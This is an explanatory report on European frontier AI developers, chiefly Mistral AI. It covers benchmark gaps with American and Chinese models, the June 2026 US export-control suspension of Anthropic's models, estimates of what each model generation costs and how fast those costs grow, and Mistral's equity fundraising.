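# Financing and competitive structure of frontier AI developers in Europe

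## Europe's AI developers and the question of how many to fund

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the world's most capable at a given time. American companies train most of them, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Europe (the European Union together with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway) has one company that regularly releases large general-purpose language models, Mistral AI of Paris. More companies there train models for a single domain, such as speech, images or defence. Each new frontier model costs more than the one before, and European developers have raised a small fraction of what their American rivals have. Governments and investors therefore have to consider how many developers Europe should fund, how much capital each would need, and for how long.

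A developer, in this sense, is an organisation that trains its own models, which many well-known AI companies do not do. Lovable, for example, a Swedish company whose software turns written instructions into working apps, built its business on models trained by others.

### One generation, from research to successor

AI developers work in generations, each a cycle of research, training and release, after which the company needs a more capable model to stay competitive. Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large 4, which the company nicknamed "Le Chonk", illustrates this cycle.

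Developing a model starts with research, in which engineers train small models to test designs and mixtures of training data, and discard much of what they try. In the training run that follows, thousands of chips adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia chips over two months at its own European data centres, according to The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*. If every chip ran the whole time, that comes to just under 6 million chip-hours. This computing power is called compute, and it is measured in chips, chip-hours, arithmetic operations or megawatts of electricity. These units are hard to convert into one another. For example, Mistral trained the previous model in the line, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 chips of an older type. Newer chips do more work per hour, so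 the increase from 3,000 to 4,000 chips is a poor measure of how much the compute grew.

After the main training run, the developer refines the model, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Mistral opened a preview to customers on 6 October 2026, while this stage was still under way, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reports that the company planned to let cybersecurity experts and government authorities test a version with fewer safety restrictions before publishing the finished model on 27 October.

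Large 4 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. The leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through servers that the developer or its partners control. Running a finished model to serve users, called inference, consumes compute with every request, so a popular model keeps costing money long after its training ends. Customers who run an open-weight model themselves take over that cost, but they may pay the developer nothing. Mistral earns money in other ways, including private installations for industrial companies and governments, and it intends to build specialised models for particular sectors on top of Large 4.

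The cycle soon begins again. Before Large 4, Mistral had gone about five months without a major release, and in August it began offering its customers GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. A developer whose own model has aged can keep its customers by offering another company's model, but doing so makes it partly a reseller.

AI developers spend most of the money for a generation of models before it brings in sales, and they cover that spending mainly with equity and debt. Equity is money that investors provide in exchange for a share of ownership. The company doesn't have to repay it, but the existing owners are left with a smaller share. Debt is borrowed money that the company must repay with interest, and lenders often secure it on chips or buildings. In 2026, Mistral borrowed US$830 million for a data centre outside Paris, then raised €3 billion of equity in September, according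 to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). Research depends heavily on equity because a failed experiment leaves nothing for a lender to seize and resell.

### The developers

| Developer | Country | Domain | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | France | Language, code, documents and images | General-purpose |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Switzerland | Language (the publicly funded Apertus models) | General-purpose |
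| AMI Labs | France | "World models", which learn to predict physical surroundings | General-purpose in aim |
| DeepL | Germany | Translation | Specialised |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | Images | Specialised |
| Helsing | Germany | Defence | Specialised |
| ElevenLabs | United Kingdom | Speech | Specialised |
| Wayve | United Kingdom | Driving | Specialised |

Google DeepMind would rank first by capability on any list of European AI developers. It is based in London, but Google owns it and pays for its compute, so most rankings count its models as American and it does not need European capital.

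Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom* reports that the German developer Aleph Alpha stopped training large general models and moved into consulting after failing to keep pace. In April 2026 it announced a tie-up with the Canadian developer Cohere. That leaves Mistral almost alone among European developers of such models. A study by the investor Prosus and the data company Dealroom, summarised in The Decoder's *Europe's AI paradox is record adoption that funds foreign ecosystems*, found no other European company with significant language-model releases. Prosus invests in European technology and would gain from the extra growth capital the study recommends, but the rankings support this finding.

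Europe does, however, have dozens of small language models. The headline of an interview by Kostanic (2026), *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*, puts the number of national models at 35. Governments and universities built most of these to serve a particular language or country. Whatever their value for that purpose, they have not produced a strong general model.

### How far behind

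The testing firm Artificial Analysis, on its page *Mistral*, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, with subjects including office work, software engineering, physics and factual knowledge. In November 2026, Mistral Large 4 scored 26 at its high setting, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the top-ranked American model, scored 65. An earlier Mistral model, Medium 3.5, scored 5, so Mistral gained 21 points in one generation but still had only 40% of Claude's score.

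The gap with China is narrower. In October the preview of Large 4 scored 38 on an older version of the index, the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The same preview scores 25 on the current version because the tests are harder. At least five Chinese open-weight models did better on the older version, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 39 to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46. Moonshot has since released a successor to one of them, Kimi K3, which had scored 44.

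Price may be a bigger problem for Mistral than the gap of a few points in score. MiMo-V2.6-Pro is about the same size as Large 4 but cost $0.13 per test task, compared with $1.13 for Mistral's preview at list price. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, roughly a third of the size, scored 42 at $0.25 per task. A customer who wants an open-weight model and doesn't object to a Chinese one could get a better score for less money.

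Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, answered at the launch that Large 4 beats the Chinese models "on certain aspects, including cyber". Large 4 did beat MiMo-V2.6-Pro on one test of complete cybersecurity tasks, scoring 82% against 79%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 78%. OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 Astra scored zero, but it had declined tasks, so its score doesn't measure its skill. Large 4 did worse than most of its rivals on the two other tests in the firm's cybersecurity index, and its overall index score was 50, against 56 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

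Counting models is a cruder method but gives a similar picture. In November 2026 the economics columnist Soumaya Keynes wrote in *Where is Europe’s AI boom?* that just one of the 64 top large language models is European. Her column names no dataset for the figure, and it does not match the obvious candidate, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which tracks "notable" models. For 2025 the index lists 50 from the United States, about 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from France, the United Kingdom and Canada, according to Data Party THU in *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*. That is nearly 90 models, not 64. OpenAI alone released 19 notable models that year, compared with two from all of Europe. One in 64 is therefore plausible, but the ranking behind it is unknown, and the Artificial Analysis scores are a better guide to the size of the gap.

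Computing capacity explains much of this. Kostanic cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the EU held roughly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity between 2022 and mid-2026, while the United States held about 72%. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* includes figures from a group of policy writers who put the American share at 80% and Europe's at 5%.

### The June 2026 cut-off

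For most European businesses, none of this mattered much as long as they could rent the best American models. They learned on 12 June 2026 that they could not count on that access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the US government issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government cited national security. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted by LBC. The Free Press Journal reported that it took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone.

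Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days later, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. European governments had no part in either decision.

Mensch took advantage of this in a column for *Le Monde*, which ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* reports. He argued that the owner of a closed model can raise its price, retire it or cut it off without notice, and that Europe would end up with second-tier export versions. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells the alternative. But the June order had already illustrated his point, and it turned a question about industrial competitiveness into one about security of supply. In late November, 59 European founders and scientists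 asked the EU's heads of government for several measures, including dedicated AI funding in the bloc's 2028–2034 budget. Britain has set up a £500 million fund for AI start-ups.

The episode shows that a foreign government can interrupt access to a closed model overnight, which is a narrower conclusion than Mensch draws from it. A domestic developer protects against that only for work its own model can do, so a company that needed Fable 5 for its hardest tasks could not simply have moved them to a much weaker system. Open-weight models also offer some protection, whoever trained them, because nobody can switch off a copy running on a customer's own servers. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal think tank, warns of security risks in building on them.

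### How many developers, and how much for how long

An article in IPS Journal argues that American and Chinese giants already exploit their size at home and abroad, so the EU should give targeted support to one "European champion". It names Mistral as the only realistic candidate. By contrast, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation prefers a network of reliable partners, including companies in Canada and South Korea, to dependence on any single provider.

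Estimates of the money required differ even more, mainly because they cover different things. Keynes mentions, but plainly does not believe, the idea that the EU could catch up by spending roughly €800 billion over three years to build a frontier model. The EU's own upper estimate for its sovereign AI plans is €18 billion. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American companies, commissioned research that estimated a potential cost of €115 billion over ten years. Its members would lose business to a European supplier, so they have a reason to favour a high estimate. Mensch, in turn, has a reason to argue that the spending is worthwhile, whatever the amount.

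Backers have to choose the total sum and the number of developers together, however large the sum. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they commit €12 billion in total and that one generation of frontier model costs €2 billion. Split equally, the money would pay for six generations at one developer, two at each of three developers, or one at each of six. With seven developers, none could afford to finish a frontier model.

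The result changes if each generation costs twice as much as the last. A lone developer with €12 billion spends €2 billion on the first generation and €4 billion on the second, leaving €6 billion when the third costs €8 billion. It can fund two generations, compared with six when costs stayed constant. Three developers with €4 billion each can fund one generation apiece, as can six developers with €2 billion each. When costs double every time, doubling a developer's money buys at most one more generation. Concentrating the funds on one company still helps it, but for a much shorter time than it would if costs were constant. After that, the company's prospects depend on funding depth, which is the ability to raise capital again for the next generation, even after a disappointing one.

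Treating the available funding as a fixed sum is a simplification. A fund that backs Helsing because it wants to invest in defence would not necessarily put the same money into Mistral if Helsing did not exist, and two rival developers may attract investors that one would not. Specialised developers can also train much smaller models, so a share of the money too small to train a frontier model may be ample for speech or translation. The assumption applies most directly to public budgets and publicly owned supercomputers, where a euro or chip-hour given to one developer is unavailable to another.

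## What each new generation of frontier models costs

The €2 billion cost per generation in that example was invented. Real figures are scarce because developers keep their accounts by year rather than by model, and most private companies publish none. The evidence improved considerably in 2026. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June, and in October Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. None of these sources includes a cost per model, but they allow a rough estimate.

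### From the final run outwards

Outsiders can estimate the cost of the final training run better than any other cost, since it depends only on the number of chips, how long they ran and the hourly price. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024, used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the high values gives $1.2 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate for the final runs of all the models OpenAI released over about a year, including GPT-4.5, is around $500 million.

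Mistral works at a much smaller scale. The final training run of Large 4 took just under 6 million chip-hours, which would cost between $9 million and $18 million at the same H100 rental prices. Mistral's chips were newer and probably cost more per hour, but even at double the top price the run would have cost about $35 million.

Most of the computing happens before the final run. Besides running small-scale tests, engineers generate artificial training data, start runs that fail and train models they never release. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, meaning all compute not used to serve customers. That was ten times the cost of its final runs. The $5 billion includes $3 billion that press reports gave for training. The reports also gave a yearly charge of $1 billion for research whose cost OpenAI had spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two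 years and counted the other $2 billion on that basis.

The Hong Kong listings of Z.ai and MiniMax added to limited evidence from one company in one year. Denain and Wu found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%. None of the three companies separates failed runs from successful experiments.

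These shares imply that total research compute is four to ten times that of the final run. Earlier estimates were lower. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed that experiments and failed attempts brought a model's total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run. The newer ratios would be higher in any case because they cover all of a company's research, some of which benefits later models or none at all. But the company has to pay for that research too, so on the newer ratios, a developer planning a €100 million final run should expect to spend €440 million to €1 billion on research compute.

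Staff are the other big research cost. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put research staff at 29% to 49% of development costs, or 19% to 33% excluding employees' pay in shares. OpenAI's recent accounts suggest this proportion has stayed high. Its research and development expense was $19.18 billion in 2025, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026), while Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for research compute that year. If the projection was roughly right, about $10 billion went on other things, most likely pay.

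Data is the cost with the least evidence. The one large public figure is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had sued it over copyright, which DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* lists among the company's liabilities. That equals about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but a legal settlement is a poor guide to what a developer would pay for licences from the start. Generating synthetic data uses compute, so its cost is already included in the research figures.

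Unlike training costs, inference costs grow with use, and paying customers cover at least some of them. OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is largely inference, was $7.5 billion in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. The share of compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell from 44% to 27% in a year, even though revenue grew fourteenfold.

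### Where the $9.7 billion for Anthropic comes from

Epoch AI has broken down a period's spending at three developers. The figures are in millions of US dollars.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Staff | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (projected) | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 (with other costs) | – | 9,700 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 48 | 86 | 314 |
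| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 72 | 48 | 312 |

The two Chinese rows come from listing documents, but Anthropic's does not. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI added the two to get total spending of $9.7 billion. The same report gave $4.1 billion for training models and a gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The rest must have gone to staff and other expenses. The total therefore covers a year of running the whole company, including its sales force and its customers' usage, and is not the cost of a single model.

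The estimate was also too low. Anthropic's prospectus gives operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Epoch AI's two compute figures add up to $6.8 billion, which was close. Most of the error came from the other costs, which were $5.3 billion rather than the estimated $2.9 billion. One possible reason is that The Information's loss figure was EBITDA, a measure of earnings that excludes depreciation and, in many companies' versions, pay in shares.

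Even the corrected figure goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's compute cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

If a generation lasts about a year, OpenAI's annual research and development expense is the closest figure to a price for one at the frontier. This expense was $7.81 billion in 2024, as Ed Zitron first reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Where's Your Ed At), and $19.18 billion in 2025. It includes speculative research that a more frugal company could skip. It excludes inference, marketing and administration, which brought OpenAI's total costs for 2025 to $34 billion (Fortune, 2026).

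### How fast the cost rises

The most cited growth rate, 2.4 times a year, comes from Cottier and colleagues. They took 41 models that had ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at their release, up to the end of 2023, and estimated what each final run cost in hardware and energy. Since a developer keeps its chips after a run, they charged each run only for the value that the chips lost in the meantime:

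cost of a run ≈ value of a chip at the start × chip-years used × 0.32

The 0.32 depreciation rate means that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips make it obsolete. Energy is added to this hardware cost. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 2.0 to 2.9. Leaving out Google's in-house chips, whose prices are estimates, raises the rate to about 3.

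The trend held reasonably well for at least two more years. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, growth of 2.4 times a year gives $230 million after two years. Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average, which would make it $460 million, near Epoch AI's estimate for the year of GPT-4.5.

The higher rate, 3.5 times a year, appears in *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics that Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Epoch AI gives no derivation beside it, but two other figures on the page imply a similar rate. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49 times each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives roughly 3.4. The gap between 2.4 and 3.5 is therefore probably due more to which models each figure covers than to accounting. Cottier and colleagues included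 systems of all kinds since 2016, such as the game-playing AlphaZero, while the newer rate seems to reflect the faster growth in the cost of language models.

Spending by whole companies has grown at similar rates. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic, which spent $433 million in 2023, and threefold a year at OpenAI.

| Growth per year | What grows | Source |
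|---|---|---|
| 2.4× | Lost hardware value and energy in the final run, 2016–2023 | Cottier and colleagues |
| 2.5× | Rental price of the final run, 2016–2023 | Cottier and colleagues |
| 2.5× | Price of buying the training hardware outright, 2016–2023 | Cottier and colleagues |
| 3.5× | "Training costs" of frontier models, as of November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| 2.5× | OpenAI's research and development expense, 2024 to 2025 | Where's Your Ed At; ProPakistani |
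| 3× and 4× | All compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, as of November 2026 | Epoch AI |

European policy papers have applied both of the main figures more broadly than the evidence allows. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a French think tank, applies the 2.4 figure to "model training costs" in general. The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels writes that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5 times a year, which would cover experiments and salaries as well as training.

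The cost of the final training run can fall while total development costs rise, so the final run alone is a poor measure of what a generation costs. OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it was getting better returns from refining the model after its main training. Over the same period, its yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

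### Five generations in a row

A developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for every generation in turn. Suppose it releases one a year, the first costs C, and each costs g times as much as the one before. After n generations it has spent

S = C + Cg + Cg² + … + Cgⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying every term by g gives the same list moved along by one year. Subtracting the original list cancels everything except the new last term and the old first one, so gS − S = Cgⁿ − C, and therefore

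S = C(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

With a first generation of €0.5 billion and five generations, the two published growth rates give these amounts, in billions of euros:

| Generation | g = 2.4 | g = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 75.0 |
| Total | 28 | 105 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The starting cost, C, is set low at €0.5 billion, about what OpenAI spent on final training runs alone in 2024. The total rises in proportion to C, so starting from €5 billion, which is closer to OpenAI's spending on research compute that year, would raise the two totals to about €280 billion and €1 trillion.

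The last generation accounts for 59% of the total cost at the lower growth rate and 72% at the higher rate of 3.5 times a year. At the higher rate, a developer that had raised €30 billion could pay for four generations but would need another €75 billion for the fifth. Investors in the first round are therefore betting mostly that other investors will fund the later generations.

The supply of chips is one good reason to doubt that costs can grow this fast for five years. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, half the growth rate of training compute. Training runs can outgrow the supply only by taking an ever larger share of it. If training compute slowed to 2.5 times a year and chips kept improving at the present rate, costs would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and the five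 generations would cost €9 billion instead of €28 billion or €105 billion.

Training time also limits how much compute developers can use. They have increased training compute partly by running their chips for longer, and the length of a frontier run has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that runs will last a full year by around 2029, though it could happen anywhere between 2026 and 2036. Epoch AI considers longer runs unlikely. If runs stop getting longer, developers could add compute only by using more or better chips.

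Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. In June 2026 it expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations within months. Even so, more financing has been available than many people would have guessed. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI later identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

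A developer could also stop growing because it misjudged demand. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how much customers will want. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on what happens if revenue grows fivefold in a year when the company had planned for tenfold: "then you go bankrupt."

### What it costs to follow

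The price of any given level of ability falls over time, even as the best model gets more expensive. A fast follower, a developer that reproduces frontier capability some months later at lower cost, tries to build a business on that falling price.

Costs have fallen fastest for running models. According to Epoch AI, the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Newer models need far less computation to reach the same score, and better chips also reduce the cost. In a separate review of its 2025 research, Epoch AI concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available in less than a year, partly through open models small enough to run on a personal computer. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which matched the scores of closed models from six or seven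 months earlier.

Reproducing a model also gets cheaper, although the evidence for this is weaker. Better chips alone cut the cost of repeating a given training run by about a third each year. The bigger saving should come from skipping experiments. Sometimes it helps a follower just to know that something is possible. Denain and Wu list several ways a follower can learn what works: reading publications, picking up rumours, studying how a rival's model behaves, or training on that model's output (distillation). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

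If followers skip experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research compute than of OpenAI's. This is true of MiniMax, at least if its video models are counted, but not clearly true of Z.ai. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

Even without that saving, a follower can pay much less than the leader by waiting. Suppose it is exactly one year behind and repeats last year's frontier run on this year's chips. Last year's run cost 1/g of today's, and better chips divide that cost by a further 1.49. The follower therefore pays 19% of the leader's current cost at g = 3.5, and 28% at g = 2.4. For the five generations above, the total falls from €105 billion to about €20 billion at g = 3.5, and from €28 billion to about €8 billion at g = 2.4. A follower only six months behind would pay 44% or 53% of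 the leader's cost, respectively.

Following costs much less than leading, but the follower's costs grow at the same rate as the leader's, so a company that can afford one round may be unable to afford the third. The follower's product also loses value quickly, because several other companies can copy the same model at about the same time. The method works only while there is a model to copy, and a follower that relies on querying American models could lose access to them as suddenly as foreign users lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Whether Europe should accept this dependence is a question of policy as much as cost.

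### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known argument that frontier models are cheap is based on a model from DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", published in December 2024, gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market as a version of the H100 with slower connections.

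This figure is believable as the price of V3's final run, since Epoch AI's range of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour would give $4.2 million to $8.4 million. It is also low. If Epoch AI's ranges are right, OpenAI's run for GPT-4.5 took between 30 and 140 times as many chip-hours. A fairer comparison is the original GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3 and whose final run would have cost roughly $80 million at rental prices. If V3 was at least as capable, the cost of reaching that level fell about fourteenfold over those 21 months, or 4.5 times a year. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques attributes DeepSeek's gains to changes in the model's architecture, its training methods and the speed of the links between chips.

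DeepSeek itself stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, chip purchases, and the further training that turned V3 into R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. If final runs made up the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, V3 would have needed between $25 million and $58 million of research compute in total. That estimate, which still excludes salaries, is low by American standards but between four and ten times the original figure.

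The accounts that Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed in 2026 give a better idea of what it costs to run a company that follows the frontier. Z.ai spent $312 million in six months of 2025, a rate of more than $620 million a year, and MiniMax spent at a rate of about $420 million a year. These annual rates are 110 and 75 times DeepSeek's figure. If Z.ai's spending has since grown by even a factor of 2.4 a year, it will have reached about $1.5 billion in 2026.

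Customers did not pay for much of it either. Anthropic's expenses were two to three times its revenue. Epoch AI's data put the ratio at nearly six for MiniMax, which had $53 million in revenue over nine months, and more than eleven for Z.ai, which had $27 million over six, although its *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* gives two to three for all three companies. Both Chinese companies say they do not expect to make a profit for the foreseeable future.

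Chinese models have also grown. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Parameter count is a poor guide to training cost, since many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, but K3 probably cost more to train than V3.

### The €800 billion estimate

At the other extreme, Keynes mentions a figure of €800 billion over three years. She attributes it only to "some" and gives no calculation. No original study has been found, so the figure is best treated as a claim reported in her column rather than a research finding.

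The €800 billion figure is too large to be the cost of training one model or building one large data centre. OpenAI's entire research and development expense in 2025, including salaries, was about $19 billion, and €800 billion would cover that about 40 times. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre needs $38 billion of upfront investment, so if a euro is worth about a dollar, €800 billion would build about 21 of them. Few data centres are that large today.

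The €800 billion figure makes more sense as the cost of matching an American leader's total compute for three years, including the compute it uses to serve customers. Anthropic's compute spending was running at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026 and growing fourfold annually. Three years on that path would cost 40 + 160 + 640, or $840 billion. The similarity may be a coincidence, and there is no evidence that anyone arrived at €800 billion this way. The calculation also assumes that growth would continue at its present pace and that Europe would match all of it, with three-quarters of the money spent in the final year.

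Anthropic's commitments are less steep. They total a similar amount, about $895 billion for compute and other purchases, but the contracts run until 2045 and only half of the amount falls before 2031.

The Centre for Future Generations (then the International Center for Future Generations) proposed a much smaller budget over the same three years. It wanted the EU to give €30–35 billion for "competitive compute" to a new joint AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva. The laboratory would pursue several approaches to trustworthy AI and would not have to serve a billion users, which accounts for some of the difference. Timing could account for much of the rest. If costs multiplied by 3.5 each year, the same project's €30–35 billion would become €370–430 billion after two years.

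## Equity investment and the depth of European capital

Mistral described its €3 billion round of September 2026 as the largest equity fundraising ever by a European technology company. The same money would have bought about one month of compute at Anthropic's rate of spending that quarter. Whether Mistral can raise much larger sums depends on what investors will pay for a share of the company and on who in Europe has that much to invest.

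### Why research runs on equity

Suppose a bank lends €100 million for research that has a 30% chance of producing a model customers will pay for, and the bank recovers nothing if the research fails. To get back €110 million on average, it would have to collect €367 million when the research succeeds. Few companies would agree to those terms. An investor who buys shares faces the same odds, but the possible gain has no limit. If the shares rise tenfold in the 30% of cases that succeed, the investor triples the money on average.

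Dilution is the share of the company that existing owners give up to new investors. It equals the new money divided by the post-money valuation, which is the value of the whole company including that money.

ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025. The round raised €1.7 billion in total at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, so ASML received 11.1% of the company, in line with the 11% that The Straits Times reports. All the investors in the round together received 14.5%. This diluted an existing 20% stake to 17.1%, but the company now had €1.7 billion more in cash.

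A year later Mistral sold about another 14% of the company. ASML invested again, but Mistral's announcement gives no amounts for individual investors. If ASML had not invested, its stake would have fallen from 11.1% to 9.5%, worth roughly €2 billion on paper. Keeping its stake at 11.1% would have cost about €330 million.

The valuation matters as much as the amount raised. If investors in 2026 had still valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, including their new money, its existing owners would have given up 26% of the company for the same €3 billion. A developer whose latest model disappoints therefore needs money to catch up just when its shares are worth less.

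Rising costs can have a similar effect even when everything goes well. Between 2025 and 2026, Mistral's round and its valuation both grew about 1.8-fold, so the share it sold hardly changed. Suppose the valuation keeps growing at that pace, but the rounds have to grow 2.4-fold a year, the lower of the two published growth rates for training costs. Mistral would then sell 19%, 25% and 34% of the company in its next three annual rounds, leaving today's owners with 40%. The third round would be €41 billion. Revenue could cover part of the need, but selling the same share each year would not raise enough to keep up with costs.

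### Mistral's five rounds

Arthur Mensch, who came from Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in 2023 with Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, both from Meta. They raised their first €105 million within weeks, before they had a product.

| Date | Round | Amount | Post-money valuation | Share sold | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Seed | €105 million | About €240 million | 44% | Lightspeed (US) |
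| December 2023 | Series A | €385 million | About $2 billion | 21% | Andreessen Horowitz (US) |
| June 2024 | Series B | €600 million, of which €132 million was debt | About €5.8 billion | 8% | General Catalyst (US) |
| September 2025 | Series C | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | 15% | ASML (Netherlands) |
| September 2026 | Series D | €3 billion | More than €21 billion | 14% | Samsung Electronics (South Korea), with the Scaleup Europe Fund (EU) and PSG Equity (US) |

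The valuations of the first three rounds come from press reports at the time, and the shares sold are calculated from the equity alone. Excluding debt, the five rounds raised about €5.7 billion, more than half of it in the last one. On these figures, Mistral's owners before the seed round would now hold about 30%, or less after counting shares issued to employees.

Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists 23 investors in the company's Series D, roughly half of them based in Europe. The European investors include the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the Belgian state-owned bank Belfius and, as a new shareholder, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. The American investors include Nvidia, which also supplies Mistral's chips, and funds managed by BlackRock.

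### The distance from OpenAI and Anthropic

In June 2026 the data company PitchBook put total fundraising at about $4 billion for Mistral, $186 billion for OpenAI and $161.25 billion for Anthropic, according to ServerNews. Mistral's total probably includes loans, because its four equity rounds up to that point raised only about $3 billion. Adding the Series B debt and the $830 million it borrowed for a data centre brings the sum to about $4 billion.

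All three companies have raised more since then. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its stock-market flotation in November and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI had received the first $11 billion of a new round by 6 November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

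| Developer | Total to June 2026 | Raised since | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | $4 billion | $3.5 billion (€3 billion) | $7.5 billion |
| OpenAI | $186 billion | $11 billion | $197 billion |
| Anthropic | $161 billion | $118 billion | $279 billion |

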